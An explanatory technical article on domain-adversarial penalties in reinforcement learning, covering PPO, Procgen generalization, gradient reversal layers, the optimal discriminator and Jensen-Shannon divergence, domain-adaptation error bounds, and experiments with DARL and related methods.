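# Adversarial penalties that make a reinforcement learning agent's features hide which level or domain it is in

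## Training levels, agent encoders and the idea of hiding the level

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. An agent that practises on a small set of game levels often scores well on those levels and badly on new ones, partly because it can recognize each training level and memorize what worked there. A domain-confusion penalty is meant to prevent this. It adds a second neural network, the discriminator, which is trained to predict the domain from the agent's internal features, while the agent is trained to produce features that make this prediction fail. A domain is any source of observations that the designer wants to hide, such as a level, a visual style, a simulator or the real world. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Li, François-Lavet and colleagues,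 2021) traces the idea to supervised learning, where researchers had labelled data from one domain and wanted a classifier that also worked in another domain, for which they had no labels.

### Policy, return, actor and critic

At each time step the agent receives an observation (in a video game, an image) and picks an action. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in situation s. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, discounted so that later rewards count less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is slightly below one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

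Many agents have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic predicts how much return the agent can still expect from its current situation, called the situation's value, V(s). If the critic predicted a return of 6 and an action leads to a return of 8, the action has an advantage of 2, and training makes the actor more likely to choose it next time.

In on-policy training, the agent learns only from episodes generated by its current policy, so the training data change whenever the policy does. For example, an agent that keeps falling off the first ledge never sees the second, but once it clears the first, its data fill up with new frames. The policy's visitation distribution in a given level is how often it reaches each state there.

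Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the on-policy algorithm behind much of the work on domain confusion. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It alternates between playing a batch of episodes and making several passes of updates over that batch, and it limits how far the policy can profitably move each time. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A the action's estimated advantage. For each step PPO maximizes

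min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds r inside the stated range. With ε at 0.2, making a good action more likely pays off only until it is 1.2 times as likely as before. The limit matters a good deal. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all. PPO has lasted: *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular on-policy algorithms, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still takes it as the starting point.

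### One encoder for two jobs

A game image of 64 × 64 pixels in three colours is a list of 12,288 numbers. The early layers of the network, called the encoder E, turn this list into a shorter vector of features, Z, which the actor and critic use in place of the image. In the agent that Li and colleagues built, Z has 50 entries. In the usual PPO design, which Roy and Konidaris (2020) describe in *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion*, the actor and critic share most of their weights and split only after the encoder. The loss combines the actor's clipped objective with the critic's squared prediction error, so training the critic to predict better also changes the features the actor depends on.

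Experiments conflict on whether the actor and critic should have separate encoders. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that training two separate networks fails because the actor's gradients are sparse and noisy, so it needs the critic's denser signal to learn useful features. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that PPO with separate encoders scored higher than shared PPO on both training and test levels, and also beat a shared model with four times as many parameters. Li and colleagues trained the encoder on the critic's loss and the domain-confusion penalty, but not on the actor's loss. A penalty on "the encoder" can therefore affect the actor, the critic or both, depending on the method.

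### How Procgen measures overfitting to levels

Most tests of level-hiding use Procgen, a suite of 16 small video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Each level comes from an integer seed, which fixes the layout, the background, and the kinds and positions of objects. The same actions in the same level always have the same result. In easy mode, the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps. In hard mode, it trains on 500 levels, usually for 200 million steps. Both modes test the agent on levels drawn from the full range of seeds, so nearly all of them are new to it. The generalization gap is the return on training levels minus the return on unseen levels.

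To put raw scores on a scale, Cobbe and colleagues give each game a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of an agent trained with its view of the screen masked, and the ceiling is at or near the best achievable score. The table compares the easy-mode PPO scores from Raileanu and Fergus with these limits.

| Game | Blind score | Ceiling | PPO, training levels | PPO, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
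| CoinRun | 5 | 10 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Ninja | 3.5 | 10 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Maze | 5 | 10 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 10 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Plunder | 4.5 | 30 | 6.1 | 5.2 |

In Maze, the agent scores 82% of the way from floor to ceiling on its training levels and 10% on new ones. In Heist, where the player must collect keys to reach a gem, it does worse on new levels than an agent that cannot see. In Plunder, the gap between training and new levels is below one point, but only because PPO has hardly learned the game. A small gap is therefore a good result only if the training score is also good.

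The same pattern appeared earlier with hand-made levels. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on one level of a Zelda-like game came close to the maximum score on that level but often scored below random play on others. Training on more levels can close the gap, but Cobbe and colleagues needed as many as 10,000 levels to do so in their games. In the simpler grid worlds of MiniGrid, *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) found that 1,000 were enough.

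Better training also helps, even without hiding the level. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, by Mohanty, Poonganam and colleagues, reports on a 2020 competition that allowed 200 levels per game and 8 million steps. The PPO baseline scored 0.20 on the normalized scale, and the winning team scored 0.61. The winners used an algorithm related to PPO, shifted the training images at random and rescaled the rewards. Any improvement from a domain-confusion penalty has to be compared with gains of this size.

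### A black background and a blue one

The game Ninja shows how an agent can come to recognize a level. A ninja runs and jumps to the right across ledges, avoids bombs, and earns a reward of 10 at the end of the level. Raileanu and Fergus compare two levels whose opening frames show the same arrangement of ninja, bombs and platform. The correct move in both is to go right. A PPO agent finishes the level with a black background in 24 steps and the one with a blue background in 50.

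With the usual discount factor of γ = 0.999, the opening frame has a value of about 9.76 in the black level and 9.51 in the blue level. A critic that cannot distinguish the levels can do no better than predict 9.64 for both, which is wrong by about 0.13 each time. The quickest way to remove this error is to use the colour, which has no effect on the game but reliably indicates how long a level will last among the 200 training levels. The PPO agent that Raileanu and Fergus trained on 200 levels did predict a higher value for the black level.

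Once the shared features carry the level's identity, the actor can use it too. Ninja is deterministic, so a series of moves that worked once will work again. The standard agent has no memory of earlier frames, but the background shifts slightly as the ninja advances, so each frame can mark a place on the route. The actor can then learn to jump at a particular patch of black without connecting the jump to the ledge. On a new level with a similar background, the same features trigger the same jump even though the ledge is somewhere else.

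It is uncertain how much agents recognize training levels and replay learned routes in practice. Raileanu and Fergus tracked the critic through one Ninja level and found that its predictions rose almost linearly with the step number, which suggests that the agent had stored how many steps were left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such pattern. This is good evidence that the first agent recognized the level, but only indirect evidence that it replayed a route, because they recorded predicted values rather than actions. Another experiment by Cobbe and colleagues tested behaviour more directly. They trained agents on levels in a fixed order, always starting from the same one, and in most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the order was made random, the results showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

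Garcin and colleagues measure how much an agent's features reveal about which training level it is in, using the mutual information between features and level, I(Z;L), here called level information. They also prove that the generalization gap has an upper bound that shrinks as the level information in the actor's features falls. When they gave the actor and critic separate encoders, level information fell by 20% in the actor's features and rose by 35% in the critic's, relative to a shared encoder. As the Ninja example suggests, it is the critic that benefits from knowing the level.

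### Two models of the same task in different domains

The case for hiding the domain depends on what differs between domains, and the literature has two standard models of these differences. Both build on the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a task by its states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for rewards.

In a block MDP, the agent sees an observation that an emission function, q(x|s), produces from a hidden state s. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) extends the model to a family of environments that share the same hidden states, actions and transitions but have different emission functions. Roy and Konidaris, who also hold the rewards fixed, illustrate it with Visual Cartpole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The physics is the same in every version, but one has a green cart on a pink background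 and another has a brown cart on a green background. The model also assumes that each observation belongs to exactly one hidden state. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) uses this condition to distinguish block MDPs from the harder case in which the agent sees only part of what it needs.

Hiding the domain looks harmless here, because the best push depends on the position and motion of the cart and pole, not on the colour. The critic doesn't need the colour either, since identical physics and rewards give a hidden state the same value in every domain. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that if the encoder recovers the hidden state, a policy that is optimal in the training domains is also optimal in the test domains. It adds that generalizing to a new emission function can be impossible unless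 the emission functions share some structure, so an encoder that ignores four familiar backgrounds may still fail on a fifth.

A contextual MDP allows much more to change. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) defines it so that every context c has its own transitions, rewards and distribution of starting states. It also notes that if the agent can see the context and there are only K possible contexts, it can learn K separate models, which is sensible when those contexts are known. Garcin and colleagues treat a level as such a context, fixed for the whole episode, and an agent that has memorized 200 levels can be described in the same way, as having learned a separate model for each one.

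Procgen levels fit this second model because they differ in layout and dynamics as well as colour, so the case for hiding the level is doubtful. In Maze, the walls determine the best move but also differ from level to level, so features that encode the walls also reveal much about which level it is. The problem is milder in Ninja, where the actor does not need information about the level, at least in the opening frames, but the critic needs it to predict value accurately.

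### The penalized objective

The methods differ in how they measure confusion, but they share one form:

L = L_agent + λ · L_conf

L_agent is the ordinary loss, for instance that of PPO. L_conf is the confusion loss, which is low when the discriminator D cannot tell the domains apart. The penalty weight λ sets how strongly confusion counts against reward, and setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary agent. D trains on the same features to tell the domains apart, so it keeps adapting as the encoder changes. Roy and Konidaris use this objective. Li and colleagues get a similar effect by reversing the discriminator's gradient before it reaches the encoder. Raileanu and Fergus maximize their objective, so they subtract the penalty, and their discriminator predicts which of two frames came earlier in the episode instead of identifying the domain.

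The formula does not specify which information the encoder removes. Any change that makes D less able to identify the level lowers L_conf. An encoder that produced the same vector for every image would minimize L_conf but be useless, and only L_agent penalizes this. D's failure to identify the level also does not prove that the information is gone, because a different network might still find it.

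It also leaves open whether control suffers, though the choice of the penalty weight λ gives a first hint. Raileanu and Fergus tried six values from 0.001 to 0.2. On Procgen, the smallest value, 0.001, worked best. On control tasks where only the background video changed, which is close to a block MDP, the best value was 0.1. We would expect a difference in this direction if hiding the level hurts control more when the levels themselves differ. But the two benchmarks also differ in reward scale and several training settings, so this hundredfold difference is limited evidence.

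## How a domain classifier and a reversed gradient change an encoder

The reversed gradient in Li and colleagues' agent comes from image classification. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced it to adapt a classifier from a labelled source domain, such as computer-generated house numbers, to an unlabelled target domain, such as photographed ones. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, extended the work and gave the model its usual name, the domain-adversarial neural network. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) still lists the method among the common techniques for this problem.

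### One training step

The encoder E passes its features z to a label predictor, which predicts the image's class, and to the discriminator D, which estimates the probability that the image came from domain 1 rather than domain 0. In a reinforcement learning agent, the actor and critic replace the label predictor. Ganin and Lempitsky trained on batches of 128 images, half from each domain.

In the forward pass, all 128 images go through the encoder, and their features go to both the label predictor and the discriminator. The task loss, L_task, covers only the 64 source images, because only they have labels. The domain loss covers all 128. For one image it is the cross-entropy

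L_D = −[ d · ln D(z) + (1 − d) · ln(1 − D(z)) ]

where d is 1 for an image from domain 1 and 0 otherwise. The loss is small when D gives a high probability to the correct domain.

In the backward pass, the software computes the gradient of each loss, meaning how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. It then moves every weight a little way against its gradient. With θ for the weights of each part and μ for the learning rate, the updates are

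θ_task ← θ_task − μ · ∂L_task/∂θ_task

θ_D ← θ_D − μ · ∂L_D/∂θ_D

θ_E ← θ_E − μ · ( ∂L_task/∂θ_E − λ · ∂L_D/∂θ_E )

The label predictor and the discriminator learn in the ordinary way, but the encoder's update subtracts the domain gradient from the label gradient. If it added the domain gradient instead, the encoder would make the domains easier to tell apart. In the notation of the penalized objective, L_conf is −L_D.

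Standard training software minimizes a single loss and has no built-in way to give two parts of a network opposite signs. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. It follows two rules:

forward: R(z) = z

backward: dR/dz = −λ · I

where I is the identity matrix. No ordinary function satisfies both, since a function that returns its input has a derivative of 1, so they call R a "pseudo-function". The layer has no weights of its own. The programmer adds L_task and L_D and minimizes the sum. The discriminator receives its normal gradient, and the encoder receives that gradient multiplied by −λ.

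The gradient of the domain loss must change sign only once, between the discriminator and the encoder. The combined objective in the longer paper by Ganin and colleagues has both a reversal layer and a minus sign in front of the domain loss. Taken literally, it would train the discriminator to misclassify domains and the encoder to make them easier to tell apart, although the paper's separate update rules are correct.

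A reversal layer also saves time because it lets every part of the network be updated at once. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes a related adversarial method that originally needed three training steps. Using a reversal layer reduced these to one, and the method labelled the regions of an image about as accurately as before.

### A worked example with one feature

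Suppose the feature z is a single number and the discriminator is D(z) = sigmoid(2z), where sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Its decision boundary is at z = 0, where it gives each domain a probability of one half. An image from domain 1 has the feature z = 1.

The discriminator gives domain 1 a probability of sigmoid(2) = 0.881, so the domain loss is −ln 0.881 = 0.127. The gradient of this loss with respect to z is 2 · (D(z) − d) = 2 · (0.881 − 1) = −0.238. The negative sign means that a larger z would make the image easier to classify. With λ = 0.5, the reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −0.5, so the encoder receives +0.119. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves z from 1 to 0.988, towards the boundary. Without the reversal layer, z would have moved away from the boundary, to 1.024.

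The discriminator learns in the same step. Its weight starts at 2 and has a gradient of (0.881 − 1) · 1 = −0.119, so the weight rises to 2.012 and the discriminator becomes slightly more sensitive to z. Together, the two updates lower the probability of the correct domain from 0.8808 to 0.8795.

In a real encoder, training cannot change z directly. Backpropagation carries the +0.119 gradient to the encoder's weights, and any change to those weights also shifts the features of other images. The task loss also acts on z. If its gradient were −0.3, the total would be −0.181 and z would rise despite the penalty. For z to fall, λ would have to exceed about 1.26.

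Ganin and colleagues show the effect of many such steps on a toy problem. The source data are two interlocking half-moons of 150 points each, one per class. The target data are similar half-moons, rotated by 35 degrees and unlabeled. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source points correctly but misclassified some target points. The same network trained with a reversed gradient classified every point in both sets correctly. Most hidden units in the ordinary network also roughly captured the rotation, and the penalty removed this pattern.

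### The best discriminator and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

The example takes the discriminator as given. To find what the encoder minimizes overall, we first need the best possible discriminator for a fixed encoder. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) derives the best discriminator for a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The same argument applies to features from two domains.

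Let p₁(z) and p₀(z) be the distributions of features in the two domains, and let both domains be equally likely. The discriminator's average loss is

−½ ∫ [ p₁(z) · ln D(z) + p₀(z) · ln(1 − D(z)) ] dz

The discriminator can choose its output separately for each z, so it is enough to maximize the bracket at each point. An expression of the form a · ln y + b · ln(1 − y) is largest at y = a/(a + b). The best discriminator is therefore

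D*(z) = p₁(z) / ( p₀(z) + p₁(z) )

which is simply the probability that a feature with value z came from domain 1.

Now put D* back into the loss. Let m be the average of the two distributions, so that D* = p₁/(2m) and 1 − D* = p₀/(2m). Each logarithm then contributes a ln 2, and the loss becomes

ln 2 − [ ½ KL(p₁‖m) + ½ KL(p₀‖m) ]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The bracket is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between p₁ and p₀. It is zero when the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.693, when they do not overlap. The encoder is trained to raise the discriminator's loss, which means minimizing the JSD.

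For example, suppose a feature can only be "red" or "green". Domain 1 produces red 80% of the time and domain 0 produces it 40% of the time. The best discriminator gives domain 1 a probability of 0.8/1.2 = 0.67 on red and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 on green. Its average loss is 0.607, so the JSD is 0.693 − 0.607 = 0.086. If the encoder changes so that both domains produce red 60% of the time, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for both colors, its loss rises to 0.693, and the JSD falls to zero.

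When the domains are equally likely, the JSD equals the mutual information between the features and the domain. If the discriminator is optimal, the penalty is therefore a penalty on the quantity that Garcin and colleagues measured as level information.

In practice, the discriminator is rarely optimal, and *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) limits the result to an "idealised setting" where it is. A weaker discriminator has a higher loss, so ln 2 minus its loss underestimates the true divergence. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes that GAN training without an optimal discriminator minimizes only a lower bound on the JSD. An encoder can reduce that bound by shifting domain information into differences the discriminator misses, without making the domains any more alike. Training the discriminator to its optimum after every encoder update would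 prevent this, but Goodfellow and colleagues thought it would take too much computation and probably overfit on finite data, so they alternated single steps instead.

### Alternative losses for the encoder

Because the discriminator is usually imperfect, it matters how the encoder responds to its mistakes. Three alternatives to the reversed cross-entropy keep the discriminator's own loss and change only the encoder's:

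- The flipped-label loss, −ln(1 − D(z)) for an image from domain 1, is the ordinary cross-entropy with the wrong domain as its label.
- The uniform-label loss, −½ ln D(z) − ½ ln(1 − D(z)), is lowest when the discriminator gives both domains a probability of one half. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, introduced it as the "domain confusion" loss.
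- The entropy loss rewards the encoder for uncertainty in the discriminator's output, which is also greatest at one half. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) proposed it for hiding sensitive attributes.

The table shows the gradient of each loss with respect to z for an image from domain 1, before multiplication by λ. As before, D(z) = sigmoid(2z). A positive gradient means gradient descent lowers z.

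| z | D(z) | Reversed cross-entropy | Flipped label | Uniform label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.005 | 1.995 | 0.995 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.238 | 1.762 | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.119 | 1.762 | 0.238 | −0.762 | −0.420 |

The reversed cross-entropy has two weaknesses. At z = 3 the discriminator is almost certain of the correct domain, so the encoder has the most to change, but the encoder's gradient is only 0.005. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, warn that this happens early in training, when the discriminator learns quickly and the encoder's gradient vanishes. At z = −1 the discriminator is confidently wrong, yet the encoder gets its largest gradient in the table, which pushes z still further from the boundary. The encoder can therefore be rewarded for moving domain 1 to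 where domain 0 used to be, even though the domains are as easy to separate as before once the discriminator has learned the swap. An optimal discriminator would rule out this reward, because its average loss never exceeds ln 2.

The flipped-label loss fixes the vanishing gradient, giving a gradient of 1.995 at z = 3. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, it has the same equilibrium as the reversed loss. It still pushes features past the boundary, though less strongly. Tzeng and colleagues (2017) use it with a fixed source encoder and train only a separate target encoder, because the loss can cause oscillation when both distributions move.

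Under the uniform-label and entropy losses, the gradient changes sign at the boundary, so a feature that crosses it is pushed back toward it. This suits agents that train on many levels. With 200 levels, the uniform-label loss is lowest when the discriminator gives each level a probability of 0.5%, whereas the encoder can also reduce the reversed loss by making the discriminator confidently predict the wrong level. A drawback of the entropy loss is that its gradient, like that of the reversed loss, nearly vanishes at z = 3.

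There is little evidence about which loss works best. Ganin and Lempitsky tried flipped labels and saw no significant improvement over the reversal layer. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* reports better results on several datasets with the entropy loss than with a loss that minimizes the likelihood of the true label. Tzeng and colleagues claimed in 2017 that their method beat earlier ones, but it also used separate encoders for the two domains, so the improvement may not come from the loss.

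### Raising the penalty gradually

At the start of training the discriminator's weights are random, so its gradient contains more noise than information about the domains. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore increase λ from 0 to 1 on the schedule

λ(p) = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. The penalty weight is 0 at the start, 0.46 at p = 0.1, 0.76 at p = 0.2 and 0.99 at p = 0.5. They used the same constant, 10, in every experiment and did not tune it.

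The schedule for λ must scale only the gradient that reaches the encoder. If λ also scaled the discriminator's own update, the discriminator would learn nothing while λ was 0 and would still be unable to tell domains apart when the penalty took effect. Ganin and colleagues kept the discriminator's factor at 1 throughout training.

Li and colleagues used the same schedule in reinforcement learning, with p rising from 0 to 1 over the first million environment steps. The penalty reaches 46% of its full strength after 100,000 steps and 99% after 500,000. They also multiplied the domain loss by a constant β, which scales the gradient for both the discriminator and the encoder, so the encoder's penalty weight is β · λ(p). Because the schedule depends only on the step count, this weight grows even if the discriminator has not learned to tell the domains apart.

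The final value of λ is harder to choose because there are no target labels to test it on. Ganin and colleagues used what they call reverse validation. They trained a classifier and used it to label the target data. They then trained a second classifier on those labels, with the source as its unlabelled domain, and tested it on source data with known labels. When they transferred sentiment classifiers between kinds of Amazon product reviews, they searched λ values from 0.01 to 1 and most often selected about 0.31.

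### The error bound behind the method

The case for making domains indistinguishable comes from a theorem about classification. Let H be the set of classifiers under consideration, and let J be the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. Apart from a term for sampling error that shrinks with more data, every classifier h in H satisfies

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d + J

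Two classifiers in H may disagree at different rates in the source and target domains. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers in H.

The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves J.

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target domain.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher than their rate of disagreement in the source domain.
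3. In the source domain, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as their source errors combined.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, plus ½ d, plus both errors of h*, which together are J.

Domain-adversarial training works on two of these terms. The task loss lowers the source error, and the penalty is meant to lower d, but the link between the penalty and d is loose. Ganin and Lempitsky show that the discriminator can give an upper bound on d if it is flexible enough to represent any disagreement between two label predictors. They suggest building such a discriminator from two copies of the label predictor and a small network that compares them. In their experiments, they instead used a few ordinary layers, a design they call "somewhat arbitrary".

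Nothing in the training controls J, and *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the encoder raises it from 0 to 1. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is right in both domains, so J = 0. The encoder then adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains now fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no discriminator can do better than chance. But the correct label is now 1 above ½ in the source and 1 below ½ in the target. Any prediction at a given point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two errors always add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is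 wrong on every target input.

This failure is hard to detect without target labels. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest judging adaptation by a low source error and a high discriminator error, and the encoder in this example has both. An agent would face the same problem if its encoder gave identical features to a frame where it must jump and to a frame from another level where it must wait. Zhao and colleagues also prove a general lower bound on the joint error when labels occur at different rates across domains.

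The penalty makes the overall distribution of features the same in every domain (marginal alignment), but it does not ensure that inputs with matching features have the same label. To address this, Tzeng and colleagues (2015) added a second loss that used a few labelled target images to keep the classes matched. Zhang and Gao (2019), in *Transfer Adaptation Learning*, still counted class misalignment among the technical challenges for adversarial methods.

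Even so, the penalty often helped in practice. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the target domain that Ganin and Lempitsky measured. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, MNIST-M shows the same digits over patches of colour photographs, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and GTSRB contains photographed traffic signs.

| Source and target | Source training only | With reversal layer | Trained on target labels |
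|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 57.5 | 81.5 | 98.9 |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7 | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 59.2 | 71.1 | 99.5 |
| Synthetic signs to GTSRB | 74.0 | 88.7 | 99.9 |

The method failed to transfer from MNIST to SVHN, whose digits are much more varied. On the Amazon reviews, the domain-adversarial network of Ganin and colleagues beat an ordinary network on nine of twelve pairs of product types, tied on one and lost on two, and its largest gain was only 2.2 percentage points. In the same experiments, an older method based on reconstructing corrupted inputs improved transfer even though it made the domains easier to tell apart. This shows that features can transfer well without hiding the domain, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem only sets an upper limit on the error.

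In all these experiments, the discriminator trained on unlabelled data from the target domain. A Procgen agent cannot access its test levels during training, so its discriminator can compare only the training levels with one another. The bound therefore does not cover a level that neither network has seen.

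## What the discriminator is asked to tell apart in reinforcement learning agents

An agent that never sees its test domain can learn what to ignore only from the differences between its training domains. The designer chooses which of those differences the discriminator is trained to detect, and this choice determines which labels the training data need. Most published agents use a classifier that predicts the domain of a single observation, which is simple with two or four domains but harder with the 200 levels of Procgen's easy mode. Roy and Konidaris replace the classifier with an estimate of the Wasserstein distance between source and target features. Raileanu and Fergus train the discriminator to predict which of two frames came first, so they need no level labels.

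### Which background is this?

Li and colleagues' method, Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (DARL), trains a discriminator to identify the background behind a simulated robot. DARL builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. SAC also rewards the policy for varying its actions. Its critic predicts the return from taking a given action in a given state, whereas PPO's critic predicts the return from the state alone.

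Each observation is a stack of three frames, which the agent crops at random from 100 × 100 pixels to 84 × 84. The discriminator takes the encoder's 50 features as input. It has one hidden layer of 100 units and four outputs, one per training background, for a total of 5,504 parameters. The labels are already known because the designer chose the backgrounds.

The encoder trains on the critic's loss and the discriminator's reversed gradient, with the usual λ warm-up, but not on the actor's loss. Its features therefore keep information that helps the critic and lose information that identifies the background. These two goals need not conflict here, because the four domains fit the block MDP model.

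The link between the discriminator's loss and level information also holds for more than two domains. With K equally common domains, the best discriminator has an average loss of

ln K − I(Z;L)

where L stands for the domain. If the features reveal nothing, the loss is ln 4 = 1.386 for four backgrounds and ln 200 = 5.298 for 200 levels.

Li and colleagues tested DARL on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physics tasks that includes a walker and a running cheetah. They trained the agents with four still images as backgrounds and tested them on two new ones, which differed in colour and in the shapes of their lines. They mainly compared DARL with SAC using the same random crops as DARL, and with DrQ, which averages the critic's estimates over several altered copies of an image. DARL had the highest test return on all four tasks and also improved the training return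 on some. Li and colleagues ran three seeds per task and presented the results as learning curves.

They then tested the trained agents on six moving backgrounds, including natural videos, bouncing coloured balls and footage of driving. On the cheetah task, SAC lost 74.1% of its return and DARL lost 23.5%, each in the environment whose features lay furthest from that agent's training features. The difference is large, but each agent has its own features, so the two percentages may come from different backgrounds.

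Li and colleagues checked what the encoder had removed by plotting the features with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. SAC's features formed separate groups for different backgrounds, while DARL's overlapped. This supports their explanation of the better test returns, although a probe can detect information that such a plot does not show.

They also replaced the reversed gradient with the uniform-label loss. This also narrowed the gap between training and test returns, but test returns were slightly lower and varied slightly more. It was slower too, because the encoder and the discriminator each needed their own backward pass. One training episode took 20.4 seconds with SAC, 23.4 with DARL and 30.3 with the uniform-label version. The reversed gradient did better with four domains, but the uniform-label loss should help most when there are many domains, which this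 experiment did not test.

Lee, Ahn and Park (2022), in *Style-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, independently tested DARL, though on different tasks. They used eight Procgen games, with 200 training levels and 100 million steps. They gave the discriminator style labels, which they elsewhere equate with level labels. The table shows their scores on unseen levels, with the standard deviation over three runs.

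| Game | PPO | DARL |
|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 30.4 ± 11.1 | 22.0 ± 10.7 |
| BigFish | 10.4 ± 3.3 | 9.1 ± 4.1 |
| Maze | 4.7 ± 0.6 | 3.7 ± 1.2 |
| Climber | 6.7 ± 1.3 | 7.0 ± 1.4 |
| Jumper | 6.0 ± 2.7 | 7.7 ± 1.5 |
| Ninja | 6.0 ± 2.8 | 7.3 ± 0.6 |
| CoinRun | 8.7 ± 1.2 | 9.3 ± 1.2 |
| Dodgeball | 4.1 ± 1.8 | 4.5 ± 2.7 |

DARL scored higher than PPO in five games and lower in three, but no difference is large compared with the spread between runs. The CoinRun scores are consistent with ten test episodes per run, which would make DARL's lead there two extra wins in thirty. In Maze, both agents scored below the blind score of 5. Li and colleagues found a clear advantage for DARL on control tasks, but it does not appear in Procgen, where levels differ in layout as well as appearance.

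### Which environment produced this state?

A year before DARL, *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, by Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, used a domain classifier to learn a world model that predicts the next observation and the reward. The model should stay accurate in new environments from the same block MDP family. For small problems, they selected the relevant variables with a statistical test, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of variables. For images, they trained neural networks instead.

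The networks split each observation into two parts. A shared encoder produces features z, which should describe the hidden state. A separate encoder for each environment produces features η, which can hold everything else. Two dynamics models predict the next z and the next η from the current action, and a decoder combines the predictions into the next image. The classifier receives only z and predicts the environment, using labels stored with each transition in the replay buffer. The overall loss is

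L = L_dynamics + α · L_reward − λ · H(C(z))

where α weights the reward predictions and the last term is the entropy loss, with H(C(z)) for the entropy of the classifier's output.

The second encoder prevents a conflict between the loss terms. The decoder needs the background colour to reconstruct the next image. If z were its only input, the penalty would push the colour out of z while the reconstruction loss pushed it back in. With the second encoder, η can carry the colour instead.

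Zhang, Lyle and colleagues tested this design in three ways, each with two training environments and ten seeds for the results:

- They trained models of the cheetah task on two background colours and measured their error on two new ones. The error was lower than that of a model trained on the pooled data without the classifier. It was also lower than with invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for features on which the same predictor is best in every environment.
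- They trained an agent to imitate an expert from two camera angles and tested it from a third. Its errors in predicting the expert's actions grew during training, but much more slowly than those of the comparison methods.
- They trained SAC to swing up a pole from a list of numbers instead of an image, and gave it a misleading extra input.

In the pole task, the extra input was a copy of one state variable, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test. The true variable contained random noise and the copy did not, which gave the agent a reason to rely on the copy during training. The observation also included the environment's identifier, from which an agent could work out the multiplier. The generalization gap was much smaller with the classifier than without it. This task tests the method directly because the harmful input is known, but it is far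 simpler than removing a background from an image.

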